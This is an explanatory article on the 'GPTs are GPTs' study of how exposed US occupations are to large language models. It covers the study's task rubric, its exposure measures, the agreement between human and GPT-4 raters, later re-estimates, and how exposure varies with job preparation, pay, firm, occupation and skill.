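# "GPTs are GPTs": How Much of US Work Is Exposed to Large Language Models

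## How the study measured exposure

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text, including computer code. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much work in the US economy LLMs could speed up. It counted a task as exposed if someone judged that an LLM, alone or with added software, could cut the time the task takes by at least half at equal quality. It reported that about 80% of workers are in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. A task can count as exposed whether the LLM would help the worker or replace them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores were still central to the debate about the future of work.

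Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and Sam Manning were affiliated with OpenAI, and Manning also belonged to the research organisation OpenResearch. The fourth author, Daniel Rock, is an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They released the first version of *GPTs are GPTs* on 17 March 2023 and revised it that August. *Science* published a further version in June 2024, whose subtitle no longer included the words "an early look".

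The title is a pun on two meanings of GPT. One is generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model ChatGPT is named after. The other is general-purpose technology, which is what economists call a technology such as printing or the steam engine. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and sets off further inventions, which people need to get its full benefit. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, quotes Rock as saying that language models meet all three conditions. The second meaning also explains the study's design, because to look for further inventions the authors needed separate counts of the work a model can speed up by itself and the work it can speed up once somebody has built software around it.

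### From occupations to labelled tasks

"GPTs are GPTs" starts with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 27.2 covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, and each task belongs to one occupation. One task for acute care nurses, for example, is to set up and monitor ventilators and catheters. O\*NET also lists 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that tasks in quite different occupations can share.

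For each item, a rater decided whether an LLM would let a worker of average expertise finish in half the time or less with equal quality, meaning that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and they set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. The test is stricter than the word "exposure" suggests. In their own trial labelling, applying the threshold came close to judging whether a model could perform the core of a task or nearly all of it.

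Raters had to imagine a worker using OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model handled only text, could take in at most 2,000 words of context, and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. The worker also had a laptop with common accessories and any software or hardware mentioned in the task description, but no other physical tools. At the time of labelling, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models and did not yet offer GPT-4.

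The full rubric has four labels.

| Label | Test | An example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model does not halve the time at equal quality | Inspectors adjust, clean or repair defective products. More than half of the task needs hands. |
| E1 | The model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, halves the time | Computer scientists apply theory to create or apply new technology. The model can learn the theory in training, and the principles fit into a text input. |
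| E2 | The model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would | Allergists prescribe medication. The model can guess at diagnoses and write prescriptions, but a person must make the final decision. |
| E3 | The model plus a system that can view, caption and create images saves significant time | The rubric lists capabilities instead, such as reading text from PDFs or editing digital images. |

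E1 covers most work that consists of writing code or of writing, editing, translating or summarising text of moderate length. For E2, the raters had to imagine products, such as a tool that searches an organisation's own records, one that gives customer service agents live suggestions for replies, or one that grades a class's essays against a teacher's criteria. E3 existed only to make labelling easier, and "GPTs are GPTs" combines it with E2 in every analysis.

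The study did not time any workers. The explanations attached to the rubric's examples mostly concern whether a model could do the work at all, and none estimates the time saved. The computer science example is generous, since a model may know a lot of theory without halving the time it takes to invent something with it. The labels are best read as informed guesses about what a model can do, even though the rubric defines its threshold by time saved.

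### From labels to scores

The labels become scores for occupations by simple averaging. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the three measures are:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha, the lower bound, counts only what the model can speed up unaided. Zeta, the upper bound, assumes that all the imagined software exists. Beta lies halfway between them. Its half weight is a convention rather than an estimate from data, and the authors justify it by the extra investment needed to build and introduce the software. The 80% and 19% figures use beta. In a 2025 interview on *Justified Posteriors*, Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Rock said he likes this middle measure more than his co-authors do.

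For example, an occupation with twenty equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, six are E2 and eleven are E0, has an α of 0.15, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.45. These values are close to the averages across occupations in the human ratings. Nine of the twenty tasks have an exposed label, but β is only 0.30 because it counts each E2 task as half. An occupation with only E2 tasks would have a β of 0.50. So "half of tasks exposed", when the measure is β, can describe a job in which software built on the model could speed up every task, but the model alone could speed up none.

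The weights on tasks also vary between analyses. O\*NET marks some of an occupation's tasks as core and others as supplemental. Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double in their summary averages, wage comparisons and industry results. They count all tasks equally when they rank occupations and when they sort them by Job Zone, O\*NET's five-step scale of how much preparation an occupation requires. They also tried weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance scores and found no significant change overall, though they concede that ignoring importance produces some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

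"GPTs are GPTs" uses 2020 and 2021 employment counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to convert its results for occupations into percentages of workers. Those counts mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy, so the headline percentages largely exclude the self-employed.

### Who rated the tasks, and how far they agreed

The study has two sets of labels, one from humans and one from GPT-4. For the human set, the authors labelled the activities that plainly required physical effort or manual dexterity, and contracted annotators labelled the rest. The annotators had experience reviewing model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make its models behave as their users and developers intend. For the other set, the authors prompted an early version of GPT-4 with a slightly reworded rubric.

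The human raters and GPT-4 rated slightly different things. GPT-4 labelled every task together with its occupation. The human raters labelled all the general activities but only some of the tasks, and the authors then applied the activity labels to the tasks. One activity, "execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier cashing checks for patrons and an online merchant e-mailing an order confirmation. The human raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity came from.

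"GPTs are GPTs" nonetheless reports a high degree of agreement between the two sets. Its statistics support this for some measures but not for others. The last column of the table below is calculated from the shares of tasks that each side gave each label.

| Measure | People and GPT-4 agree | Correlation | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 0.223 | about 75% |
| β | 65.6% | 0.591 | about 39% |
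| ζ | 82.1% | 0.654 | about 50% |

On α, people and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks, but the correlation was only 0.223. Agreement can be high by chance because E1 is a rare label, which people gave to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%. If both had assigned it at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on E1 for about 2% of tasks (0.15 × 0.14) and on "not E1" for about 73% (0.85 × 0.86), for a total of about 75%. The observed agreement rate implies that both chose E1 for only about 5% of all tasks, so GPT-4 gave the label to roughly one in three of the tasks that people had marked as exposed to the model alone.

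For zeta, people marked 47% of tasks as exposed in some way and GPT-4 marked 56%, so they would agree on about half by chance. They actually agreed on 82.1%, which implies that GPT-4 also marked about nine in ten of the tasks that people had marked. People and GPT-4 therefore broadly agree on which tasks a language model could ever speed up. They disagree on whether it needs extra software to do so, and α depends entirely on that distinction. Their averages for α are nearly identical, although the tasks they counted towards it were largely different.

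Eloundou and colleagues make their claim about overall exposure at the level of occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out. The claim is reasonable with β as the measure, although GPT-4 tends to score the most exposed occupations lower than people do. GPT-4's ratings are also not independent of the human ratings, because the researchers adjusted its prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels.

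"GPTs are GPTs" does not study the disagreements rigorously, but it notes where people and GPT-4 tended to get stuck. Some tasks, such as negotiations, would require many people to change their habits before a model was of any use. Others, such as counselling, have rules or norms that call for human judgment or empathy. Others still, such as making reservations, are already automated by existing technology. The rubric's E2 examples include one of each kind: negotiating a contract, prescribing medication and booking a table. Such cases are not easy to label from the instructions, which assign tasks with a high degree of human interaction to E0 but give negotiating a contract as an example of E2.

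### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The raters knew language models well but worked in almost none of the jobs they judged. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would need people who do the work or know it in depth. But people who know a job can still be unsure what a model can do in it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* reports a survey in which workers estimated that ChatGPT could halve working times in about 37% of their occupation's tasks. Men said they were uncertain or very uncertain about 48% of these assessments, and women about 59%. The survey covered a different set of occupations, so the 37% figure is not a direct check on the 2023 averages.

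GPT-4's labels also change with the wording and order of the prompt, the examples in it and the definitions of its terms. With a second, slightly different version of the rubric, GPT-4's average β score across 750 occupations dropped from 0.33 to 0.26. On ζ, its labels from the two versions matched 82.4% of the time, hardly more often than its labels matched people's. "GPTs are GPTs" treats neither the human nor the GPT-4 labels as the truth, but it presents the human ones as its primary results.

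A more basic doubt is whether the list of tasks describes work accurately. Competent work may depend on tacit skills that no list records, and some tasks have to wait for others, so saving time on one task may not speed up the whole job. "GPTs are GPTs" states that if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do most of their work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Better raters would not remove this problem, because any flaws would already be in the O\*NET task list before anyone labelled it.

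About two and a half years after the first version came out, Rock told Benzell and Fradkin more bluntly that exposure is not automation and that the scores were not designed to predict wages or employment. He had seen no data to support the slogan "If you're exposed, you're hosed." He views exposure as risk in the financial sense, where the outcome can be good or bad. A worker might be delighted to automate a task she hates, while a tool that only assists might let one person do the work of ten, and the other nine could then lose their jobs.

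The team also produced a separate, experimental automation score, which rates whether a model could do a task with no person involved. Only a small proportion of tasks score highly. Rock noted that the economist Daron Acemoglu had used the score in a macroeconomic model, and added that he does not love it himself.

He also said the main scores go out of date. The raters considered roughly where LLM tools were heading in the near future, not just the ChatGPT of the day, but once models gain new kinds of abilities, somebody has to revise the rubric and collect the ratings again. He thought reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had arguably made this necessary, but he was not sure he wanted to do the job a third time.

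## The share of workers exposed, and how much software adds

### What counts towards the 80% and the 19%

Both headline figures use β, which gives half credit to a task that needs extra software. Take a job with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which four are E1, ten are E2 and six are E0. Its α is 0.20 (4 ÷ 20), its β is 0.45 (9 ÷ 20, counting each E2 task as half) and its ζ is 0.70 (14 ÷ 20). People who do this job count towards the 80%, because its β is above 0.10, but not towards the 19%, which requires at least 0.50. The job would pass that threshold on ζ, because the raters thought a language model with the right software could speed up 14 of the 20 tasks.

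The threshold behind the 80% figure, a β of 0.10, is low. A job with 20 tasks meets it with two E1 tasks, four E2 tasks, or one E1 and two E2 tasks. A job described as having "at least 10% of tasks exposed" may therefore need an exposed label on 20% of its tasks to qualify, if none of them are E1.

The bar for the 19% is higher than it sounds. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly 0.50. In their results, Eloundou and colleagues describe the 19% as workers in occupations with over half of their tasks exposed, and on that wording a job needs at least one task that the model can speed up unaided. (Their abstract has "at least 50%", which would let the all-E2 job in.)

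These details are often overlooked. Lund and colleagues call the two figures the most widely cited estimate of exposure, but describe the estimate as the percentage of tasks an LLM tool can assist with, which leaves out the half credit. The 80% is the share of workers whose occupation clears a threshold, with everyone in an occupation given the same score, but it is easy to mistake for a share of work. The average β across occupations was only about 0.30 in the human ratings.

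The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed depends mostly on how heavily one counts tasks that are exposed only with additional software. Based on the human ratings, the share is 3% if those tasks are left out, 19% if they count half and up to 49% if they count fully. Eloundou and colleagues also report shares of occupations, which are close to the shares of workers but count every occupation equally, however many workers it has.

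In the abstract of the version published in *Science*, Eloundou and colleagues put the share of "jobs" with over half of their tasks affected at about 1.8% with simple interfaces and general training, and at just over 46% when they count current and likely future software. These figures differ from the 2023 ones, and the abstract gives no middle figure to compare with the 19%.

| Share with over half of tasks exposed | Model alone (α) | Software at half credit (β) | Software at full credit (ζ) |
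|---|---|---|---|
| US workers, 2023 preprint | 3% | 19% | up to 49% |
| Occupations, 2023 preprint | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| "Jobs", *Science* abstract, 2024 | 1.8% | – | just over 46% |

The 2023 preprint also uses "jobs" loosely, at one point applying it to the 19% that its results section gives as a share of workers. When comparing versions of the study, it helps to check which unit a percentage refers to, because a change of a point or two may only reflect a different unit.

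### What software adds to the model

The effect of software is easier to see in the share of tasks exposed, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Software raises that share from 15% to 47% in the human ratings and from 14% to 56% in GPT-4's, gains of 32 and 42 percentage points. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that software's average effect on exposure may be more than twice that of the models alone.

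The 15% is a share of the tasks listed in O\*NET, though the preprint's abstract describes it as a share of "all worker tasks in the US". Each task counts equally, regardless of how many people do it or how much of their time it takes, so neither the 15% nor the 47% is a share of working time.

Software roughly triples the share of tasks exposed, but it raises the share of workers past the threshold of half their tasks exposed about sixteenfold, from 3% to 49%. Most of that difference comes from the threshold. In the average occupation only about 14% of tasks are E1, so hardly any occupation passes the threshold on the model alone, but many do once E2 tasks count in full. A small change in how generously raters treat software can therefore move millions of workers across the threshold.

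Eloundou and colleagues expect so much from software because, they argue, specialised tools can make up for many of a bare language model's faults. In 2023, such a model made factual errors, raised privacy problems and lacked information about recent events. Casetext's legal research tool, for example, retrieves relevant material and summarises it, which reduces the risk that GPT-4 will get the details of a case wrong. GitHub Copilot suggests code that a programmer can accept or reject. Software can also easily supply information that GPT-4 may lack, such as the current time. They also expect a feedback loop, because models that can write code lower the cost of building the tools that make models useful.

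E2 covers software that some workplaces had already bought as well as software that nobody had built. Casetext and Copilot, for example, were on the market when the raters did their work, so the part of ζ beyond α includes tools that some workers already had in 2023. Sometimes very little software was enough to increase use. Programmers had been able to use versions of the model behind ChatGPT for some time, but use took off only when OpenAI added a chat window, which the rubric counts as part of the model alone.

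### The argument for a general-purpose technology

These results provide much of the support for the title's claim that GPTs are general-purpose technologies. Eloundou and colleagues rely on other research for evidence that language models keep improving, such as the jump in exam results from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They use their own ratings to argue that the models can spread through the whole economy and lead to complementary innovations. Most occupations have at least some exposed tasks, which they take as a sign that language models can matter almost everywhere. The gap between α and ζ shows how much further the effects could reach through software that the models make possible.

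The breadth of the ratings is good evidence that language models could be useful in many kinds of work. It is weaker evidence that they will spread, since a rating records what a model could do and not whether anyone uses it. The authors say they did not analyse adoption systematically. They cite a few commercial surveys and name cost, regulation, the availability of data and trust in the models' output as factors that could hold adoption back. For example, a lawyer who has to check every citation against the original documents may save little time. Earlier research on whether machine learning is a general-purpose technology looked at job postings, which at least show what employers are trying to hire for.

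The case for complementary innovation is weaker. A rater could label a task E2 if it was "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time the task takes. The gap between α and ζ therefore measures how much useful software knowledgeable people could imagine in 2023, not whether firms would build it or whether it would work or pay for itself. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the full benefits of such technologies require slow and expensive changes in how businesses operate, and they do not forecast when these will come.

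Economists care whether a technology is general-purpose because of what that implies for growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at its higher level but stopped growing faster. They argue that general-purpose technologies have longer-lived effects, partly because they lead to new products, better processes and reorganised businesses. Light bulbs were useful in a very wide range of workplaces, so they would probably have done well on a test of breadth. The two cases differ in what people go on to invent and reorganise, which one round of task ratings cannot measure. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the ratings also leave out any effect on capital or on total factor productivity, the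 part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

The 2023 results are consistent with the claim that "GPTs are GPTs", meaning that language models are a general-purpose technology, but they don't establish it. A general-purpose technology must, among other things, be widely applicable, and the study provides decent evidence that language models are.

### How far the count moves with the weight on software

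The half weight in β was not measured, so an obvious check is to change it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) did this in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, as part of a full re-estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They kept the four labels and the 50% time threshold, rewrote the definitions for 2026 systems, and had seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) label all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a newer release of O\*NET.

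Each model rated every task under two conditions. In the first, it received little more than the occupation, the task and the rubric. In the second, it also received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with six facts about working conditions, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion. It then split the task into two to five subtasks and based the label on the one that took most of the worker's time. This keeps the label for a mostly physical task from being decided by a small part that AI can speed up, such as writing up notes afterwards.

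The researchers combined the seven sets of scores in two ways. One is a plain average. The other weights the models so that the combined score best matches data on which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude models for. The researchers also weighted each task by its estimated share of working time, whereas the 2023 study only distinguished between core and supplemental tasks.

The table below shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 as the weight on tasks that need extra software or image tools rises from 0 to 1. Both sets of new labels come from the runs with the added passages and instructions.

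| Weight on E2 tasks | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New labels, plain average | New labels, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels and the usual half weight, 36.2 million workers, or 27.7%, are above the line. This figure uses GPT-4's labels and the 19% uses human labels, so it is not a correction of the 19%. More importantly, the count depends heavily on the weight. With the same jobs and labels, lowering the weight to a quarter removes about 26 million workers, and raising it to three quarters adds about 25 million.

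The new labels are less sensitive to the weight on E2 tasks because they put fewer tasks in that category. In 2023, GPT-4 labeled 41.4% of tasks as needing extra software or image tools. With the added passages and instructions, the seven newer models labeled between 12% and 24% of tasks that way, and six of them assigned E1 more often than GPT-4 had. Whether exposure looks higher or lower than in 2023 therefore depends on the weight. Both sets of new labels give a higher count of exposed workers than the old labels if only E1 tasks count, and a much lower one if E2 tasks count in full.

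Mouchel and colleagues call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", since it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. They are right about that question, because a government deciding whom to offer retraining might reasonably count software that is five years off, and a firm planning next year's budget might not. But Eloundou and colleagues had a somewhat different reason for the half weight, which was that building and introducing software takes extra investment. Evidence on how often firms make that investment, and at what cost, could inform a weight meant as a forecast, though it could not determine what an index should be for.

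Data on AI use do not show which weight is best either. Among the five weights in the table, occupation scores correlate best with recorded Claude use at 0.5 for the 2023 labels, 0.25 for the fitted labels and 0 for the plain average. For the last two, the correlation hardly changes over that range. The 2023 labels also helped to define the record of use, because Anthropic's measure gives no credit for tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E0.

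Other choices besides the weight also change the total. At the half weight, the plain average puts 69.0 million workers above the line when the models rate tasks without the passages, workplace facts and subtask instructions, and 39.0 million with them. Mouchel and colleagues tested these additions together, so it is unclear which of them lowered the total. Fitting the scores to Claude use lowers it again, to 30.1 million. This drop is somewhat mechanical, because more than 92% of the tasks they matched to Anthropic's data show no recorded use, which leads the fit to give about half of the total weight to the model with the lowest ratings. They recommend the plain average for describing what AI can do, as opposed to what people do with it.

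The new labels also have weaknesses. The seven models are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and they were judging the abilities of much larger systems, which may have made their ratings conservative. People with experience of the jobs have not checked the labels. The study is better at showing how much the count depends on its settings than at providing a replacement for it.

### When the software becomes part of the model

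The boundary between the model and its software has also moved since 2023. The original rubric treated retrieving current facts from the internet as requiring additional software, so a task that depended on web browsing was E2.

In the 2026 rubric, the standalone system can browse the web, fill in forms, edit documents and spreadsheets, and manage e-mail and calendars. If the worker has a login, it can also use a company's internal systems through an ordinary browser. A task that this system can speed up enough by itself is now E1. E2 covers tasks that require tools with direct access to company databases, automated approvals and compliance checks, or live customer records inside a support console.

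Some of the label changes are what one would expect from this. Of the 7,641 occupation–task pairs that GPT-4 labelled E2 in 2023, the fitted version of the new index raises 1,375, or 18%, to E1. They include market research analysts gathering data on competitors' prices and judges reading pleadings and motions. But more than twice as many, 3,149, fall to E0. These include presenting a case to a jury and negotiating a bargaining agreement, even though the 2023 rubric used negotiating a contract as an example of E2. The raters, rubric and instructions all changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change in labels comes from better AI systems and how much from stricter labelling.

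For web browsing there is no such doubt, because the change is in the definition itself. α can rise when an AI company builds a formerly separate product into its chatbot, even if the work and the upper bound stay the same. The 3% of workers on α was a lower bound for a text-only chatbot in early 2023, so it doesn't measure the share that today's chatbots could affect without further software.

### Exposure by firm

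In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), Benjamin Labaschin and the original four authors combined the 2023 occupation scores with counts of each firm's employees by occupation from the data company Revelio Labs. Across 7,894 publicly traded US firms, the average firm has about 17% of its workers' tasks exposed to language models alone. That share rises to about 47% with partial integration of software (β) and about 77% with full integration. The 47% of tasks exposed in the human ratings is a separate figure that counts software in full.

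All three averages are higher than those across occupations, most clearly on ζ, where the occupation average was 0.46 in the human ratings. The mix of jobs at listed companies probably explains much of this. Labaschin and colleagues found that firms with more technology workers and more employees with AI skills tend to score higher.

"GPTs are GPTs" also found that exposure differs more between the measures than between firms on any one measure, and it suggests that building language models into corporate systems may therefore bring significant productivity gains. The scoring method explains part of this pattern. An accountant has the same score at every company, so firms' scores can differ only because of their mix of occupations, and averaging over a large workforce removes much of that difference. Including exposure through added software raises the score of every firm that employs anyone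 with E2 tasks. Two companies with identical staff would get identical scores even if one had already rebuilt its systems around a language model and the other had not started.

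## Which jobs and industries are most and least exposed

### Preparation, education and pay

Exposure rises with the preparation a job requires, up to a point. O\*NET's Job Zones range from Zone 1, for jobs that people can learn within three months, to Zone 5, for jobs that take four or more years of preparation. In the human ratings, average β rises from 0.06 in Zone 1 to 0.47 in Zone 4, then falls to 0.43 in Zone 5.

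| Job Zone | Examples | Typical income | Human β | Workers in occupations with β above 0.5 | GPT-4 α | GPT-4 ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dishwashers, floor sanders | $30,230 | 0.06 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Tellers, customer service representatives | $38,215 | 0.16 | 6.1% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Electricians, medical assistants | $54,815 | 0.26 | 10.6% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Database administrators, cost estimators | $77,345 | 0.47 | 34.5% | 0.18 | 0.85 |
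| 5 | Pharmacists, lawyers | $81,980 | 0.43 | 26.5% | 0.13 | 0.76 |

Eloundou and colleagues do not explain why exposure dips in Zone 5, the top zone. Part of the reason may be that it contains many medical jobs, in which people examine and treat patients in person.

Much of the rise comes from tasks that need extra software. In GPT-4's ratings, α hardly changes between Zone 2 and Zone 5, while ζ rises from 0.27 to 0.76. In the human ratings, exposure to the model alone rises more steeply, from an average α of 0.07 in Zone 2 to 0.23 in Zones 4 and 5. Between Zones 2 and 4, β increases by 0.31 in both sets of ratings, and tasks that need extra software account for about four fifths of that increase in GPT-4's ratings and about half in the human ones. Professional work often depends on long documents, an organisation's own records or a qualified person's final decision, and the rubric's examples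 of E2 include all three.

Exposure also generally rises with the education an occupation requires, up to the bachelor's degree. Average β in the human ratings is 0.10 for occupations that require no formal credential, 0.20 for those that require a high school diploma and 0.47 for those that require a bachelor's degree. It then falls slightly, to 0.46 for master's degrees and 0.41 for doctoral or professional degrees. The exception is a small group of occupations that typically require some college but no degree, which have a higher average β than those that require an associate's degree (0.39 compared with 0.31) but pay much less. All these averages group occupations by their typical entry requirement, so they don't show how exposure differs between graduates and non-graduates who do the same job.

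Occupations that require long preparation at a university tend to be highly exposed, but those that require long training in a skilled trade do not. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have an average β of only 0.04 and a typical income of about $56,000, while those that require short-term on-the-job training have an average β of 0.21 and a typical income of about $33,000.

The preprint's employment figures for the five Job Zones add up to about 203 million, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) put total US employment at 170.3 million in 2025. The preprint probably counts some workers more than once, because several O\*NET occupations can correspond to one Bureau occupation.

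Higher-paid occupations also tend to be more exposed, although there are many exceptions in both directions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this surprised Rock, because people had generally thought lower-paid work, such as clerical jobs, was more exposed to automation. The number of people in an occupation makes little difference to its exposure.

Well-paid jobs have higher exposure scores on average, but the link with wages is weaker after controlling for earlier measures of exposure to automation and AI. Eloundou and colleagues regressed β on average salary and eight such measures. In GPT-4's ratings, a doubling of salary is associated with a statistically significant increase in β of about 0.04. In the human ratings, the increase is about 0.02 and not significant. The earlier measures already distinguish desk work from manual work, so salary explains little of the remaining variation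 in β.

### A ranking built from abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, also found that exposure rises with wages. Their draft is dated 18 March 2023, the day after the first version of "GPTs are GPTs", and their method is quite different. They started from 52 human abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents had judged how closely each ability was related to ten applications of AI. Felten and colleagues kept only the answers about language modelling and averaged them for each occupation:

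exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

The sums run over the 52 abilities. A is how related an ability is to language modelling, L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is there. Nobody had to judge whether a model could do a particular task or how much time it would save. The scores rank occupations by exposure but do not measure what share of an occupation's tasks is exposed.

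Telemarketers rank first on this list, and 14 of the top 20 occupations are postsecondary teachers of subjects such as English, history and law. Some occupations that rank very high in "GPTs are GPTs" rank much lower here. Interpreters and translators are 78th, writers and authors 138th, and mathematicians 140th. Computer programmers are 180th, below door-to-door sales workers at 36th.

Door-to-door selling depends heavily on speaking and listening, which are closely related to language modelling, but the ability method misses that a chatbot cannot visit people's homes. The task rubric counts a high degree of human interaction against exposure. The ability scores are also not very specific to language models, since their correlation with the same team's scores for all ten AI applications is 0.979.

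Both teams used O\*NET, but their raters answered different questions, so their agreement about wages is fairly good evidence that the broad pattern is real. It is weak evidence for where any single occupation ranks. A month later, a follow-up paper, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023), added image generation and again found that highly educated, highly paid white-collar occupations may be the most exposed.

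### The top of the list

The occupations ranked most exposed in "GPTs are GPTs" depend on the measure and on who did the rating. The table lists the top occupations with their scores as percentages.

| Measure | Human ratings | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| α | Interpreters (76.5), survey researchers (75.0), poets and other creative writers (68.8), animal scientists and public relations specialists (both 66.7) | Mathematicians (100), correspondence clerks (95.2), blockchain engineers (94.1), court reporters (92.9), proofreaders (90.9) |
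| β | Survey researchers (84.4), writers (82.5), interpreters (82.4), public relations specialists (80.6), animal scientists (77.8) | Mathematicians (100), blockchain engineers (97.1), court reporters (96.4), proofreaders (95.5), correspondence clerks (95.2) |
| ζ | 15 occupations at 100, including mathematicians, tax preparers, financial quantitative analysts, and writers and authors | 86 occupations at 100, including accountants and auditors, journalists, and legal secretaries |

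Fifteen occupations have a ζ of 100% based on the human ratings, and 86 do based on GPT-4's. Eloundou and colleagues call these occupations "fully exposed", which does not mean a model could do the whole job.

GPT-4 rated tasks as exposed more often overall than the human raters did, which explains part of the gap between 15 and 86 fully exposed occupations. An occupation reaches 100% only if it has no E0 tasks, so a small difference in how often raters call a task exposed becomes a large difference in the number of fully exposed occupations. Suppose an office job has 20 tasks, each with an independent 90% chance of being rated exposed. The job then has a 12% chance of being fully exposed. With a 95% chance per task, that rises to 36%.

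People mostly labelled general activities without seeing the occupation, which probably widened the gap. An activity labelled E0 because it sounded like in-person work could keep an office job below 100% exposure.

Human raters and GPT-4 both gave mathematicians a ζ of 100%, but they disagreed about how many of the tasks required added software. GPT-4 gave E1 to all of them. The human raters' β was too low for the top five, which implies that they gave E1 to fewer than 56% of the tasks. In a conference talk, *Labor Market Impact Potential of Large Language Models*, Rock (2023) recalled critics objecting that a language model could not do mathematics. Within days, he said, a plugin connected ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. This supports the human raters' view that mathematicians needed added tools in 2023, as well as the shared view that their work was exposed.

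The order within the top five is not very reliable, because some occupations have short task lists. For example, the scores for animal scientists match those of a list of nine equally weighted tasks, with six labeled E1, two E2 and one E0. Changing one label from E1 to E0 on such a list would lower α by 11 percentage points.

A high exposure score is also different from a high risk of automation. The team's experimental automation score used ratings from GPT-4 only, and Rock listed telephone operators, telemarketers, word processors and credit authorisers among the highest-scoring occupations. These are mostly clerical jobs, whereas the exposure lists contain many researchers and writers. But the two scores are positively correlated, so work that a model could assist is often work it could also take over.

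### The bottom of the list

In 34 occupations, neither people nor GPT-4 marked any task as exposed, even allowing for added software. These occupations include dishwashers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics, short-order cooks, slaughterers, roof bolters in mines, and oil and gas roustabouts. Almost all involve handling materials, food or machinery. The list also includes athletes, so low exposure is not limited to jobs that are easy to enter.

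Five of the 34 are helpers to building workers such as carpenters, roofers and plumbers. Plumbers are not on the list, perhaps because qualified tradespeople also prepare estimates and do paperwork. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) finds plumbers near the bottom of several exposure rankings but argues that they are not immune, since software can take over paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work.

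A mostly manual job like barbering can get a fairly high score. If every task counts the same, keeping client records or ordering supplies matters as much as cutting hair, so a barber's score depends partly on how many minor office tasks O\*NET lists. The scores of the 34 occupations with no exposure also depend on which tasks O\*NET lists. Some of these workers presumably write messages or fill in forms, but this doesn't affect the score unless O\*NET lists it as a task.

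### Skills, and why scientists rank high

To see what exposed jobs have in common, Eloundou and colleagues regressed the human-rated exposure scores on the importance of O\*NET's ten basic skills and programming, each scaled from 0 to 1. The coefficients below show how β changes when one skill goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same.

| Skill | Change in β |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.62 |
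| Reading comprehension | +0.47 |
| Writing | +0.47 |
| Active listening | +0.21 |
| Mathematics | +0.16 |
| Speaking | +0.13 |
| Active learning | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | −0.15 |
| Critical thinking | −0.20 |
| Learning strategies | −0.21 |
| Science | −0.23 |

Occupations that rely on programming and writing tend to be more exposed, as one would expect of models that produce code and text, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tend to be less exposed. Eloundou and colleagues take this to suggest that current language models are less likely to affect occupations requiring the latter skills.

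That reading seems to conflict with the version in *Science*. Tech Brew (2024) reported that the most exposed jobs in that version were those of "scientists and researchers", followed by "technologists", including software engineers and data scientists. Rock described a similar result in his talk. The team linked jobs in a network by shared work activities and found that exposure to the model alone was highest among research and development staff, scientists, technology workers and teachers.

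The two results are compatible, because a coefficient compares jobs that are alike in every other skill, and scientists also read, write and program more than most people. Suppose a research job scores 0.3 higher than another job on programming, reading, writing, science and critical thinking, and the same on everything else. Programming, reading and writing add 0.47 to its predicted β, and science and critical thinking subtract 0.13, so its predicted β is still 0.34 higher than the other job's.

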